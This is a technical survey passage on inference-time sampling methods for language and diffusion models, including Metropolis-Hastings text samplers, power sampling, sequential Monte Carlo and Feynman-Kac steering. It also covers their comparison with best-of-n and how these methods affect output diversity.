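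A model can produce a correct answer that selection fails to find. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Majority voting and reward models mostly failed to pick out the rare correct samples, so the gap between that share and the share of problems where selection returned a correct answer kept widening.

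## Markov chains and particle methods: sampling towards a stated target

Markov chain and particle methods use extra computation to bring their outputs closer to a fixed target distribution, such as the tilted distribution for a chosen λ, whereas best-of-n pushes its outputs further towards the highest scores with every increase in n. A Markov chain method repeatedly revises one answer, while a particle method writes many answers in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. With unlimited computation, both would sample exactly from the target. It is much less clear how close they get with a realistic amount of computation, or whether getting close is what makes them work.

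### Metropolis-Hastings for text

A Markov chain is a sequence in which each item depends only on the one before it. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm builds a chain whose items follow a chosen target distribution in the long run. Faria and Smith's QAlign method applies this algorithm to text as follows.

1. The base model writes a complete answer y.
2. The program picks one of its tokens uniformly at random and deletes that token and everything after it.
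3. The model writes a new ending, which gives a candidate answer y′.
4. The program accepts y′ with probability A. Otherwise it keeps y. Either way, it returns to step 2.

The target stays stable if moves from y to y′ are as frequent as moves back. Writing π for the target and q for the probability of proposing a move, the Metropolis-Hastings rule achieves this with

A = min( 1, π(y′) q(y | y′) / (π(y) q(y′ | y)) ).

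Call the part that both answers share s, the old ending e and the new ending e′. If π is the tilted distribution, Z cancels and so does the probability of s, which leaves

π(y′) / π(y) = exp(λ(r(y′) − r(y))) × p0(e′ | s) / p0(e | s).

Proposing y′ from y means choosing that cut, with probability 1/|y| for an answer of |y| tokens, and then writing e′. Therefore

q(y | y′) / q(y′ | y) = (|y| / |y′|) × p0(e | s) / p0(e′ | s).

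When we multiply the two ratios, the base model's probabilities cancel too:

A = min( 1, exp(λ(r(y′) − r(y))) × |y| / |y′| ).

QAlign therefore works without access to token probabilities. With λ = 1, it has about a 37% chance of accepting a candidate of the same length whose score is lower by 1. Occasionally accepting a lower-scoring answer keeps the chain sampling from the tilted distribution instead of moving only towards higher scores.

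QAlign takes a majority vote over all the answers in the chain rather than returning the last one. For open-ended text, it uses minimum Bayes risk decoding.

### A fixed target against a moving one

Faria and Smith show that if scores are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation σ, best-of-n approximates a tilted distribution whose λ grows roughly like √(2 ln n) / σ. With σ = 1, their full formula gives a λ of about 1.6 at n = 16 and 3.1 at n = 1,024. QAlign fixes λ at a value chosen so that the chain accepted about half of its candidates on 128 training problems.

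One experiment compared the error rates of QAlign, best-of-n, majority voting and weighted voting as the number of floating-point operations increased. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with a reward model trained for that task. QAlign's error kept falling up to 4,096 solutions per problem. Best-of-n had a lower error for a while, but its error then began to rise. Majority voting levelled off early, and weighted voting fell behind QAlign after roughly 9 × 10¹⁴ operations. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and adds irrelevant clauses. QAlign needed a lot of computation on those problems to match majority voting, which doesn't use a reward model.

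They also tested a general-purpose reward model on Tülu3-8B-SFT, with 1,024 samples per question. The table's last column is for a version of the same model that its makers had trained further on human preferences.

| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Weighted voting | QAlign | Preference-trained model, majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
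| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

The gap between QAlign and best-of-n overstates the benefit of the Markov chain. Majority voting without any scores also beat best-of-n by almost 9 points, so much of QAlign's lead probably comes from its final vote. Weighted voting is a fairer comparison because it targets the same tilted distribution and also ends in a vote. Weighted voting did very badly on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but on the other four benchmarks it trailed QAlign by only 3.3 points on average. QAlign beat the preference-trained model only on MATH500 and TruthfulQA.

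### The power distribution

A target distribution doesn't need a reward model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of every complete output to a power α above 1 and rescales:

π(y) = p0(y)^α / Σ p0(y)^α.

This is also a tilted distribution, with the base model's log-probability as the score and λ = α − 1. Using it as a target, like ranking by likelihood, assumes that more likely outputs are better.

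Sampling each token at temperature 1/α is different from sampling from the power distribution. Suppose a model writes two letters, with probability 0.44 for "ab" and 0.28 each for "ba" and "bb". With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each complete output. Outputs starting with "a" get weight 0.44² = 0.194, and those starting with "b" get 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, so the text starts with "a" 55% of the time. Low temperature instead squares the total probability of each first letter, 0.44 for "a" and 0.56 for "b". The text then starts with "a" only 38% of the time, which makes "ab", the base model's most likely output, less likely than it was before.

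The power distribution favours a token that leads to a few very likely continuations over one that leads to many mediocre ones. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where one bad early choice can spoil everything after it.

They sample with a Metropolis-Hastings chain that builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, the program makes ten attempts to cut the text at a random point and rewrite the rest of what it has so far. It writes new endings at temperature 1/α, so a token v has probability p0(v | text so far)^α / S, where

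S = Σ p0(v | text so far)^α,

summed over the vocabulary. Most of the acceptance ratio then cancels, and what remains is the product of S over the new ending divided by the product of S over the old one. S is close to 1 when the model is nearly sure of the next token, and small when it is unsure. The chain therefore favours endings along which the model stayed confident.

Karan and Du compared this sampler, with α = 4, with a model trained on competition mathematics using the reinforcement learning method GRPO. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct.

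| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
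| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

A method with no training and no reward comes impressively close to reinforcement learning. But the most dramatic result, 73.2 against GRPO's 13.4 for Phi on HumanEval, is mainly due to a bad GRPO run that left the model worse than before. Low temperature alone gives most of the improvement on MATH500, including 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

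### Particles and their weights

Each step of a Markov chain can start only after the previous one finishes. *PreSTO* and other later work try to speed the chain up, but *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a form of *sequential Monte Carlo*. This method keeps a population of weighted partial outputs, called particles, which run in parallel.

1. The program starts 64 particles from the same prompt with equal weights.
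2. Each particle draws its next token at temperature 1/α, and the program multiplies the particle's weight by S.
3. Every 64 tokens, the program rescales the weights to sum to one and computes the *effective sample size*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 64 when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.
4. If the effective sample size is below 32, the program *resamples*. It draws 64 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so heavy particles get copied and light ones disappear. All weights then become equal again.
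5. At the end, the program returns one particle, chosen at random in proportion to its weight.

The two-letter example shows how the weights correct low-temperature sampling. About 38% of particles start with "a". Their next letter is certain, so S = 1. The other 62% start with "b" and have two equally likely next letters, so S = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Halving the weight of the "b" particles gives "a" a share of 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.31), or 55%, which matches the power distribution.

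Azizi and colleagues prove that 1/α is the best temperature for drawing tokens if the program can't look ahead. At any other temperature, a particle's weight would also depend on which token it drew. Even at this temperature, weights diverge because some particles pass through more uncertain text than others. With α = 4, a particle choosing between two equally likely tokens gets S = 0.125, while one with a 90–10 split gets 0.656, a difference of about five times after a single token. To slow this divergence, the program raises α gradually from 1 over the first 100 tokens. Removing this ramp lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 76.2% to 74.0%, and removing resampling lowered it to 72.6%.

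Power-SMC was more accurate than the other training-free methods in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B it scored 71.5, compared with 70.6 for the Markov chain, and took a small fraction of the time.

### Feynman-Kac steering

Particles can also target a distribution tilted by a reward. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) do this in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*. In their method, Feynman-Kac steering, each particle is a partly denoised picture or text.

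At chosen steps, the program multiplies each particle's weight by a factor called a *potential*, then resamples. As long as the potentials along the path to a finished output x₀ multiply to exp(λ r(x₀)), the particles converge to the tilted distribution as their number grows, whatever the individual potentials are. Good potentials give promising particles more weight early, which requires an *intermediate reward*. The simplest is the reward model's score for the network's current prediction of the finished output. A more accurate option, which takes more compute, is to finish the particle several times and average exp(r) over the results.

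One potential scores a particle by how much its intermediate reward has risen since the last check. This can penalize a particle that reached the maximum reward early, since its reward can't rise further. For images, Singhal and colleagues therefore used each particle's highest intermediate reward so far, with a correction at the last step so that the potentials multiply to the weight the target requires. They resampled at only five of 100 steps.

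When steered with four particles, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached an average ImageReward of 0.90, compared with 0.74 for best-of-4 and 0.19 for a single picture. For the larger SDXL, the figures were 1.30, 1.24 and 0.87. ImageReward also guided the resampling, so GenEval, which checks whether a picture matches its prompt, is a better test. On GenEval, steering beat best-of-4 by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points across four models. Best-of-4 alone would therefore have produced most of the improvement over a single picture.

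Steering has a bigger advantage over independent sampling when the wanted outputs are rare. In a test meant to help find dangerous behaviour, using eight particles raised the share of a small text diffusion model's outputs that were toxic from 0.3% to 64.7%. At a base rate of 0.3%, eight independent draws would include at least one toxic text only 2.4% of the time. Particles can do better because the program selects repeatedly, and each round starts from the particles kept from the previous one.

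The image results provide little evidence about whether the particles follow the tilted distribution, because in practice the method is a search that abandons low-reward candidates early. With λ = 10, a picture whose reward is 0.5 higher gets about 150 times the weight, so resampling four particles usually means copying the best one. Singhal and colleagues also report the highest-reward picture of the four.

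### Do the samplers reach the target?

In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that power sampling works in much the same way. They found that the samplers do not converge to the power distribution on practical budgets, and concluded that they act as a search for likely text.

Their evidence on particles is strong. With 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end of generation, the particles had only 6 distinct beginnings among them. The final answers all had nearly the same likelihood, which hardly changed when α went from 1.5 to 4, although a higher α should favour likelier text. Azizi and colleagues' own figures support this evidence, since on average only about 14 of the 64 particles survived each resampling.

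The Markov chain has a similar problem. Two versions of a long block of text can differ by tens of nats in log-likelihood, and a candidate that is 10 nats worse in the acceptance ratio has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted. Over 400 steps, Talwar and colleagues' chains stagnated as α grew, much like a hill climber that only accepts likelier text. Karan and Du had found that accuracy was fairly stable for any α above 2, which fits this explanation.

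This problem affects QAlign less because the base probabilities cancel out of its acceptance rule, leaving only the difference in reward and the ratio of lengths. The user can choose λ to keep the acceptance rate near 50%. But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove convergence, since many accepted changes may only rewrite the last few sentences.

If the samplers are searching for likely text, a simpler search should work as well. Talwar and colleagues tried best-of-16 at low temperature, ranking the answers by average log-probability per token. They also tried a version that, every 64 tokens, keeps the 4 most likely of 16 partial answers and copies them. To test the target itself, they fine-tuned models towards the power distribution with a method called Power-RLOO.

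| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
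| Best-of-16 with copying | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | did not converge | did not converge | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

Plain best-of-16 matched or slightly beat Power-SMC in four of the six columns. Three of those columns are for GPQA, a test of 198 questions, and the margins there were under one point. On MATH500, best-of-16 trailed by 3.4 points for the base Qwen model and 2.8 for Phi. The version that copies partial answers closed most of that gap, but scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC on GPQA. Simple selection recovers most of the gains, but neither version does so everywhere.

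The results for Power-RLOO are mixed. Talwar and colleagues write that best-of-n outperformed it on GPQA, but in their table Power-RLOO is ahead for both models on which it converged, by 4.5 points for Qwen-Instruct. For Phi, it barely beat low-temperature sampling. Their evidence that Power-RLOO is closer to the target is good but incomplete. The training loss equals the KL divergence from the target minus ln Z, and Z is unknown, so a falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the target but not how far away it still is.

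### When the target itself favours short answers

Power-RLOO failed on the base Qwen model because its outputs collapsed into very short texts. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps to explain why. A model can write at most two tokens, and at each step it is equally likely to write "a" or to stop. It therefore stops immediately with probability 0.5 and writes "a" or "aa" with probability 0.25 each. Raising these probabilities to the power α = 2 gives weights of 0.25 for stopping immediately and 0.0625 for each longer output, so the model stops immediately two thirds of the time. At α = 4 it does so 89% of the time.

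Each long text is improbable, but there are very many of them. Raising every probability to a power makes each long text less likely relative to short ones, and their number no longer makes up for it. The Markov chain and particle samplers avoided this collapse toward short texts, which Talwar and colleagues attribute to the samplers' failure to converge. In Karan and Du's experiments, the power sampler's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model. The instruction-tuned models did not collapse under Power-RLOO either, probably because their chat training had taught them how long an answer should be.

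### Repairs and counter-evidence

Theodoropoulos and colleagues found an error in how the original Markov chain handles length. When an answer ends early, later rewrites run only up to its current length, so the chain can shorten an answer but never lengthen it. In the two-token example, the chain eventually gets stuck on one-token texts, and half of the time the text is an unfinished "a", which has zero probability under the target. The correction lets every rewrite run to the full permitted length. With this change, the total variation distance from the target in the example falls below 1% after ten steps.

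Theodoropoulos and colleagues also run several chains at once, each with a different α. Chains with a low α explore more freely, and chains with neighbouring values of α can swap texts. A swap always goes through if the chain with the lower α has the more likely text, so a chain with a higher α that is stuck can move to a more likely text. They report that this improved substantially on a single chain.

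In *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper of the same main title, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) changed where the chain cuts the text. If a model chooses induction at token 10 of a 500-token proof, a uniformly random cut reopens that choice only 2% of the time. Their sampler cuts more often at positions where the entropy of the next token has just jumped, and it corrects the acceptance rule to keep the target the same. They prove that, in an idealized tree of equally good choices, the number of steps needed grows with the number of decisions instead of the length of the text.

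Real entropy jumps are a rougher guide. A language model judged 19.6% of the cuts at these jumps on MATH500 to be at real decision points, compared with 5.6% of uniform cuts. Accuracy on MATH500 still rose from 67.4 to 71.9 with Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison with best-of-n. For each question, best-of-n drew samples until it had used at least as many tokens as the chain, including the tokens in rejected candidates, and then selected the sample with the highest average log-likelihood.

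| Model | Benchmark | Best-of-n, ordinary draws | Best-of-n, low temperature | Entropy-cut chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| | HumanEval | 49.1 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| | AIME 2026 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| | HumanEval | 68.4 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| | AIME 2026 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

The chain beat the better version of best-of-n in five of six cases, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, its lead over ordinary best-of-n was not statistically significant. For Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500, picking the most likely of many low-temperature samples scored 74.4, below the 77.6 for a single such sample. Finding likely text therefore can't fully explain the chain's success.

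Azizi and colleagues had also compared Power-SMC with best-of-64, and Power-SMC scored 1.0 to 12.2 points higher in all six comparisons. Some of the disagreement with Talwar and colleagues may come from how each group ranked the samples. Azizi and colleagues picked the sample with the highest log-likelihood. In Talwar and colleagues' tests on the base Qwen model, ranking by total instead of average log-probability lowered best-of-16 from 67.2 to 62.6 on MATH500, a bigger change than most of the gaps in dispute.

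Talwar and colleagues argue convincingly that these samplers do not draw from the power distribution. The evidence that plain best-of-n can replace these samplers is weaker, especially in mathematics.

### Sharpening answers instead of paths

*Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) points out another problem, which is that even a perfect sampler can make the base model's most likely answer less likely. Suppose that three lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.2, lead to one answer, and a single line with probability 0.4 leads to another. The base model gives the first answer 60% of the time. Setting α = 2 squares each path's probability, so the three paths have a combined weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, while the single path has 0.16. The first answer's probability then drops to 43%.

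The method adds up the support for each answer before sharpening it. If two answers have support of 0.6 and 0.4, squaring and renormalizing raises the first to 69%. The method uses separate exponents for reasoning and for answers, so it can sharpen the reasoning only mildly and keep several lines of argument. It also resamples particles before drawing their next tokens, so that copies of the same text can diverge immediately.

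Wang and colleagues tested their method with three models on four benchmarks, and it had the highest average accuracy in all twelve combinations. The method is closely related to majority voting because, with no sharpening of the reasoning and a very large exponent for the answers, its target puts nearly all the probability on the base model's most common answer.

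## Diversity: what each method does to the range of outputs

Sharpening a distribution reduces the variety of outputs, and most other ways of raising quality do the same to some degree. People use "diversity" to mean three things here: variety among the outputs users receive, variety among the candidates a selection method chooses from, and whether a rare output can still occur.

In best-of-n, the pool is as varied as the base model's outputs, but the winners of many separate runs are usually less varied, and a rare output with a mediocre score almost never wins. Guidance and steering usually make the pool less varied, since every draw comes from the shifted distribution. This can make a later selection step less useful. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* that if parallel runs all follow the same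 line of thought, the selector has only paraphrases to choose from, and drawing more samples stops helping.

### Measures of variety

For text, the simplest measure is *distinct n-grams*, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-word sequences. It counts two paraphrases of one idea as variety, and it tends to fall as texts get longer because common phrases recur. *Self-BLEU* measures how many words and phrases the texts in a set share, so a lower value means more variety, but it also measures only wording.

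For images, *recall* is roughly the share of real reference images that have a generated image close by. In *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026) consider recall a poor measure of methods that increase variety, because the reference set is often narrow and new kinds of image may lie outside it.

The *Vendi score* estimates the effective number of different items in a batch, without needing a reference set. To calculate it, a program puts the similarity of every pair into a matrix, divides the matrix by the number of items, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues. Ten identical images score 1, and ten completely dissimilar ones score 10. The score depends heavily on the similarity measure. Lee and colleagues report 4.25 for batches of five images from Stable Diffusion 3, while Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, report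 1.80 for batches of four from the closely related Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Most of that gap probably comes from the similarity measure, so Vendi scores from different papers are not comparable.

A high Vendi score can also reflect useless variety. One method that Li and colleagues tested pushes the images in a batch apart as the model generates them. At a strong setting, it raised the Vendi score from 4.27 to 4.62, but recall fell slightly, from 0.503 to 0.491, and FID worsened from 16.7 to 23.2. The images differed more from each other but did not cover more of the range of real photographs.

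Another weakness of averaging over pairs, emphasized by Lee and colleagues, is that a batch can have a large average distance and still vary in only a few ways. Three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2 have the same average distance as the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 4/3, but the points on the line vary in one direction and the corners in two. In practice this mattered little for small batches. When Lee and colleagues optimized batches of five images, a pairwise objective reached a Vendi score of 4.801, and one that treated the batch as a whole reached 4.802.

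A *pass@k curve* plots pass@k against k. Suppose one model solves each problem on half its attempts, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 10 the first reaches 99.9% and the second is still at 50%. The curve shows whether drawing more samples solves more problems. It doesn't measure variety among correct answers, so a model that gives the same correct proof every time gets a perfect score.

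### Three correct answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. It gives correct answer A 40% of the time and correct answers B and C 10% of the time each, a ratio of 4:1:1. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, a large set of these correct answers has a Vendi score of 2.38.

A yes-or-no checker gives all three correct answers the same score. A graded score might give 0.90 to A and C, 0.91 to B, and 0 to wrong answers. The table shows each correct answer's share of the correct answers that a method returns.

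| Method | A | B | C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67% | 17% | 17% | 2.38 |
| Best-of-n, yes-or-no checker, any n | 67% | 17% | 17% | 2.38 |
| Best-of-50, graded score | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 1.04 |
| Soft best-of-50, graded score, λ = 10 | 66% | 18% | 16% | 2.42 |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.05 |

With the checker, more draws make a correct answer more likely without changing the 4:1:1 ratio. With the graded score, best-of-50 returns B whenever the pool contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰. Users therefore almost always get B, even though the pool contains all three answers 99% of the time. The power distribution favours A instead, because it changes the ratio to 4⁴:1:1, or 256:1:1.

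Soft best-of-50 uses the same draws and graded score as best-of-50, but it almost preserves the original ratio. A score lead of 0.01 multiplies B's weight by only e^0.1, or 1.11, while a lead of 0.9 over the wrong answers multiplies the weight of A and C by about 8,100. Tilting the base distribution with λ = 10 would have the same effect. How much variety a method loses therefore depends on the score and the strength, as well as on whether the method shifts or selects.

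### Raising the guidance weight

In June 2026, Li and colleagues measured how the guidance weight affects the diversity of Stable Diffusion 1.4's outputs, using prompts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Both recall and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set, fell as the weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5. At 7.5, a common default, recall was 0.503 and the Vendi score was about 4.3 for the ten images of each class.

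Some of this loss can be avoided with almost no drop in quality. Applying guidance only within a limited range of noise levels raised recall to 0.564 and the Vendi score to 4.59, while precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, fell only from 0.833 to 0.826. Li and colleagues' own method instead changes the starting noise, moving it towards regions where the conditional and unconditional predictions differ less. It reached a recall of 0.569 and a Vendi score of 4.69 at a precision of 0.825.

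The loss has an exact formula, which Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) derive in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*. Let q be the distribution of guided outputs. The ratio q(x) / p(x) is the product of q(x) / p(x | c) and p(x | c) / p(x). Taking logarithms and averaging over guided outputs gives

KL(q ‖ p(x)) = KL(q ‖ p(x | c)) + average of ln( p(x | c) / p(x) ).

The last term measures how well the outputs fit the condition. Without guidance, the first term on the right is zero. Guidance therefore moves the outputs away from the unconditional distribution by their KL divergence from the conditional distribution plus their gain in alignment with the condition. By this measure, guidance can't improve alignment without narrowing the outputs relative to everything the model could produce.

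If V is the divergence on the left, e^−V is a measure of breadth. For a method that keeps some outputs in their original proportions and drops the rest, it equals the unconditional probability of the outputs that remain. For the Gaussian example of guidance, with mean 2 and variance 1 under the condition and mean 0 and variance 4 without it, the figures are:

| Distribution | Alignment gain (nats) | KL from conditional (nats) | Breadth |
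|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, no guidance | 0 | 0 | 44% |
| Sharpened product, w = 3 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 24% |
| Guided deterministic sampler, w = 3 | 0.48 | 1.42 | 7% |
| Sharpened product, w = 7.9 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 14% |

The last two rows have the same alignment gain, but the sampler moves more than twice as far from the conditional distribution and keeps half the breadth. The sharpened product is a tilted distribution, so it has the highest alignment possible at a given KL divergence. Metzer and colleagues estimated this limit for real image models and found that a version of the usual sampler that adds fresh noise falls short of it.

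The same weight also reduces diversity much more for some prompts than for others. On FLUX.2, a recent image model, pictures of houses still showed different buildings and framing at w = 13, while pictures of corgis in space all had the same pose, on a bicycle in front of a galaxy, by w = 6.25. Ranking the prompts by estimated loss of breadth gave much the same order a viewer would. Across 100 ImageNet classes, the estimate's rank correlation with the loss in Vendi score was 0.75 to 0.79 for the ideal distribution but only 0.46 to 0.53 for the actual sampler, so it is a rough guide to what users would notice.

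Guidance can also make rare kinds of output disappear in practice. Lee and colleagues built a toy distribution with eight common clusters in an inner ring, which held 80% of the probability, and eight rarer clusters in an outer ring. Guided samples covered the inner ring and missed all the outer clusters. Changing only the starting noise, so that the samples in a batch began further apart, recovered all sixteen clusters. The guided model could evidently still produce the rare outputs, but ordinary random noise rarely led to them. This fits Jin and colleagues' account, in which early guidance moves most samples out of the region that leads to a weaker mode.

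Lee and colleagues also tested whether the recovered variety is useful. They trained a classifier of pet breeds on one real photograph and 16 generated ones per breed. The classifier reached 52.2% accuracy with ordinary guided images and 54.2% with their more varied images. With eight real photographs per breed, the difference disappeared.

### Steering together and steering apart

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source document. They wanted examples for training classifiers to detect these behaviours. They generated responses to 100 prompts for each of ten steering strengths and four ways of computing the steering vector. To measure variety, they looked at the range of vocabulary within each response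 and at how far a compression program could shrink the whole set of responses, since repetitive text shrinks more.

Deshpande and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that more steering "consistently reduces" diversity, but variety across responses fell with steering strength in only seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, with correlations as strong as −0.93. For sycophancy on the smaller model it rose, with a correlation of 0.73. Variety of vocabulary within a response fell much less, so a reader who checks one steered response at a time could miss that the responses have become alike. Response length may confound these results, because longer texts compress better and the larger model wrote more as steering grew stronger. The researchers truncated the texts to reduce this bias, but some of it remains.

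They then replaced the real examples of bad behaviour in a classifier's training data with steered ones from the smaller model. The best steered data beat data from a prompted model for three of the four behaviours. But the main experiment had 28 steered runs for each behaviour and only one prompted run, so comparing the best steered run favoured steering. Of the 28 steered runs for each behaviour, 19 beat prompting for unfaithfulness, 8 for sycophancy, 2 for hallucination and none for toxicity. In total, 41 of 136 steered runs beat prompting, including those from a later experiment that steered one layer at a time.

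For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, classifiers tended to perform worse when the judge rated their training examples as showing the behaviour more strongly. The rating predicted classifier performance somewhat better when combined with both coherence and diversity than with coherence alone. For unfaithfulness, adding n-gram diversity raised the correlation from −0.05 to 0.27, which is still weak for 28 runs. In the one-layer experiment, the correlation was above 0.6.

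Steering narrows outputs because it usually pushes every run in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues instead push parallel runs apart. At each token, their method collects the activations of all the runs at one layer and gives each run its own steering vector. It chooses vectors that are perpendicular to each other and increase the volume that the steered activations span. The outputs in a batch therefore depend on each other, unlike independent draws from one distribution.

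In one steering experiment, small models wrote 20 tests for each of a set of programs, and the tests were scored by the share of each program's lines they ran. Steering raised that share from 60% to 91% for Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 1. Not all of the gain is extra variety, because the share of tests that ran without an error also rose, from 12% to 42%, and a broken test may cover little or nothing. On a task that asks for scientific ideas, a judge model rated the number and variety of ideas from Qwen2.5-3B out of 10. At a temperature of 0.2, steering raised the rating from 2.7 to 5.1. Raising the temperature to 1 without steering gave 5.4, and adding steering at that temperature gave 5.8. Steering mostly makes up for a low temperature on this task, but the results show that it can widen the range of outputs as well as narrow it.

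### Selection on text diffusion models

Singhal and colleagues measured distinct n-grams for best-of-n and for Feynman-Kac steering, the particle method that copies promising partial outputs. They used three rewards with SSD-LM, a model that writes text by denoising. The table covers two of these rewards. The first is low perplexity under another language model, GPT-2, which means the text is predictable to that model. The second is a classifier's rating of grammatical acceptability. The table lists perplexity under a larger version of GPT-2, the acceptability score, and the percentages of distinct single words, pairs and triples.

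| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) | Acceptability | Distinct words / pairs / triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 23.2 | 68.3 | 46 / 83 / 92 |
| Best-of-4, perplexity reward | 13.6 | 75.6 | 42 / 77 / 88 |
| Best-of-8, perplexity reward | 11.2 | 80.3 | 41 / 74 / 86 |
| Feynman-Kac, 4 particles, perplexity reward | 11.0 | 80.0 | 40 / 73 / 86 |
| Best-of-4, acceptability reward | 19.2 | 93.8 | 46 / 81 / 91 |
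| Best-of-8, acceptability reward | 18.4 | 97.2 | 46 / 82 / 91 |
| Feynman-Kac, 4 particles, acceptability reward | 17.4 | 95.7 | 45 / 80 / 90 |

The choice of reward affected diversity more than the choice of method did. Rewarding predictable text favours common phrases, so it cut the share of distinct pairs by 6 to 10 points. Rewarding grammatical text cut it by only 1 to 3 points, because sentences can be grammatical in many different ways. The third reward, low perplexity under a much simpler language model, cut it by 5 to 7 points. Best-of-8 and Feynman-Kac steering with four particles had almost the same perplexity and distinct n-gram scores, so copying particles caused little extra loss of variety among the returned texts in this case.

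These figures don't show how varied the particles were within a run, because Singhal and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring text from each run. Near-identical particles are of little use to a user who wants several options. In their image experiments, weighting particles by the highest reward so far, instead of by the latest increase in reward, could make the particles less varied at the same λ, though the images matched their prompts better.

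### Comparisons at equal quality

Most methods can raise quality by reducing variety, so a higher quality score alone doesn't show that one method is better than another. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, argues for comparing methods across a range of diversity levels. In Buzzard's paraphrasing experiments, replacing each predicted word vector with that of the nearest real word at every denoising step raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference answers, from 30.8 to 34.2. It also raised self-BLEU from 59.5 to 81.8, which means the five paraphrases of a sentence were much more alike. Choosing at random among nearby words restored the variety, and at equal variety the quality was still higher than without replacement. Raising the guidance weight moderately above 1 also improved quality but reduced variety.

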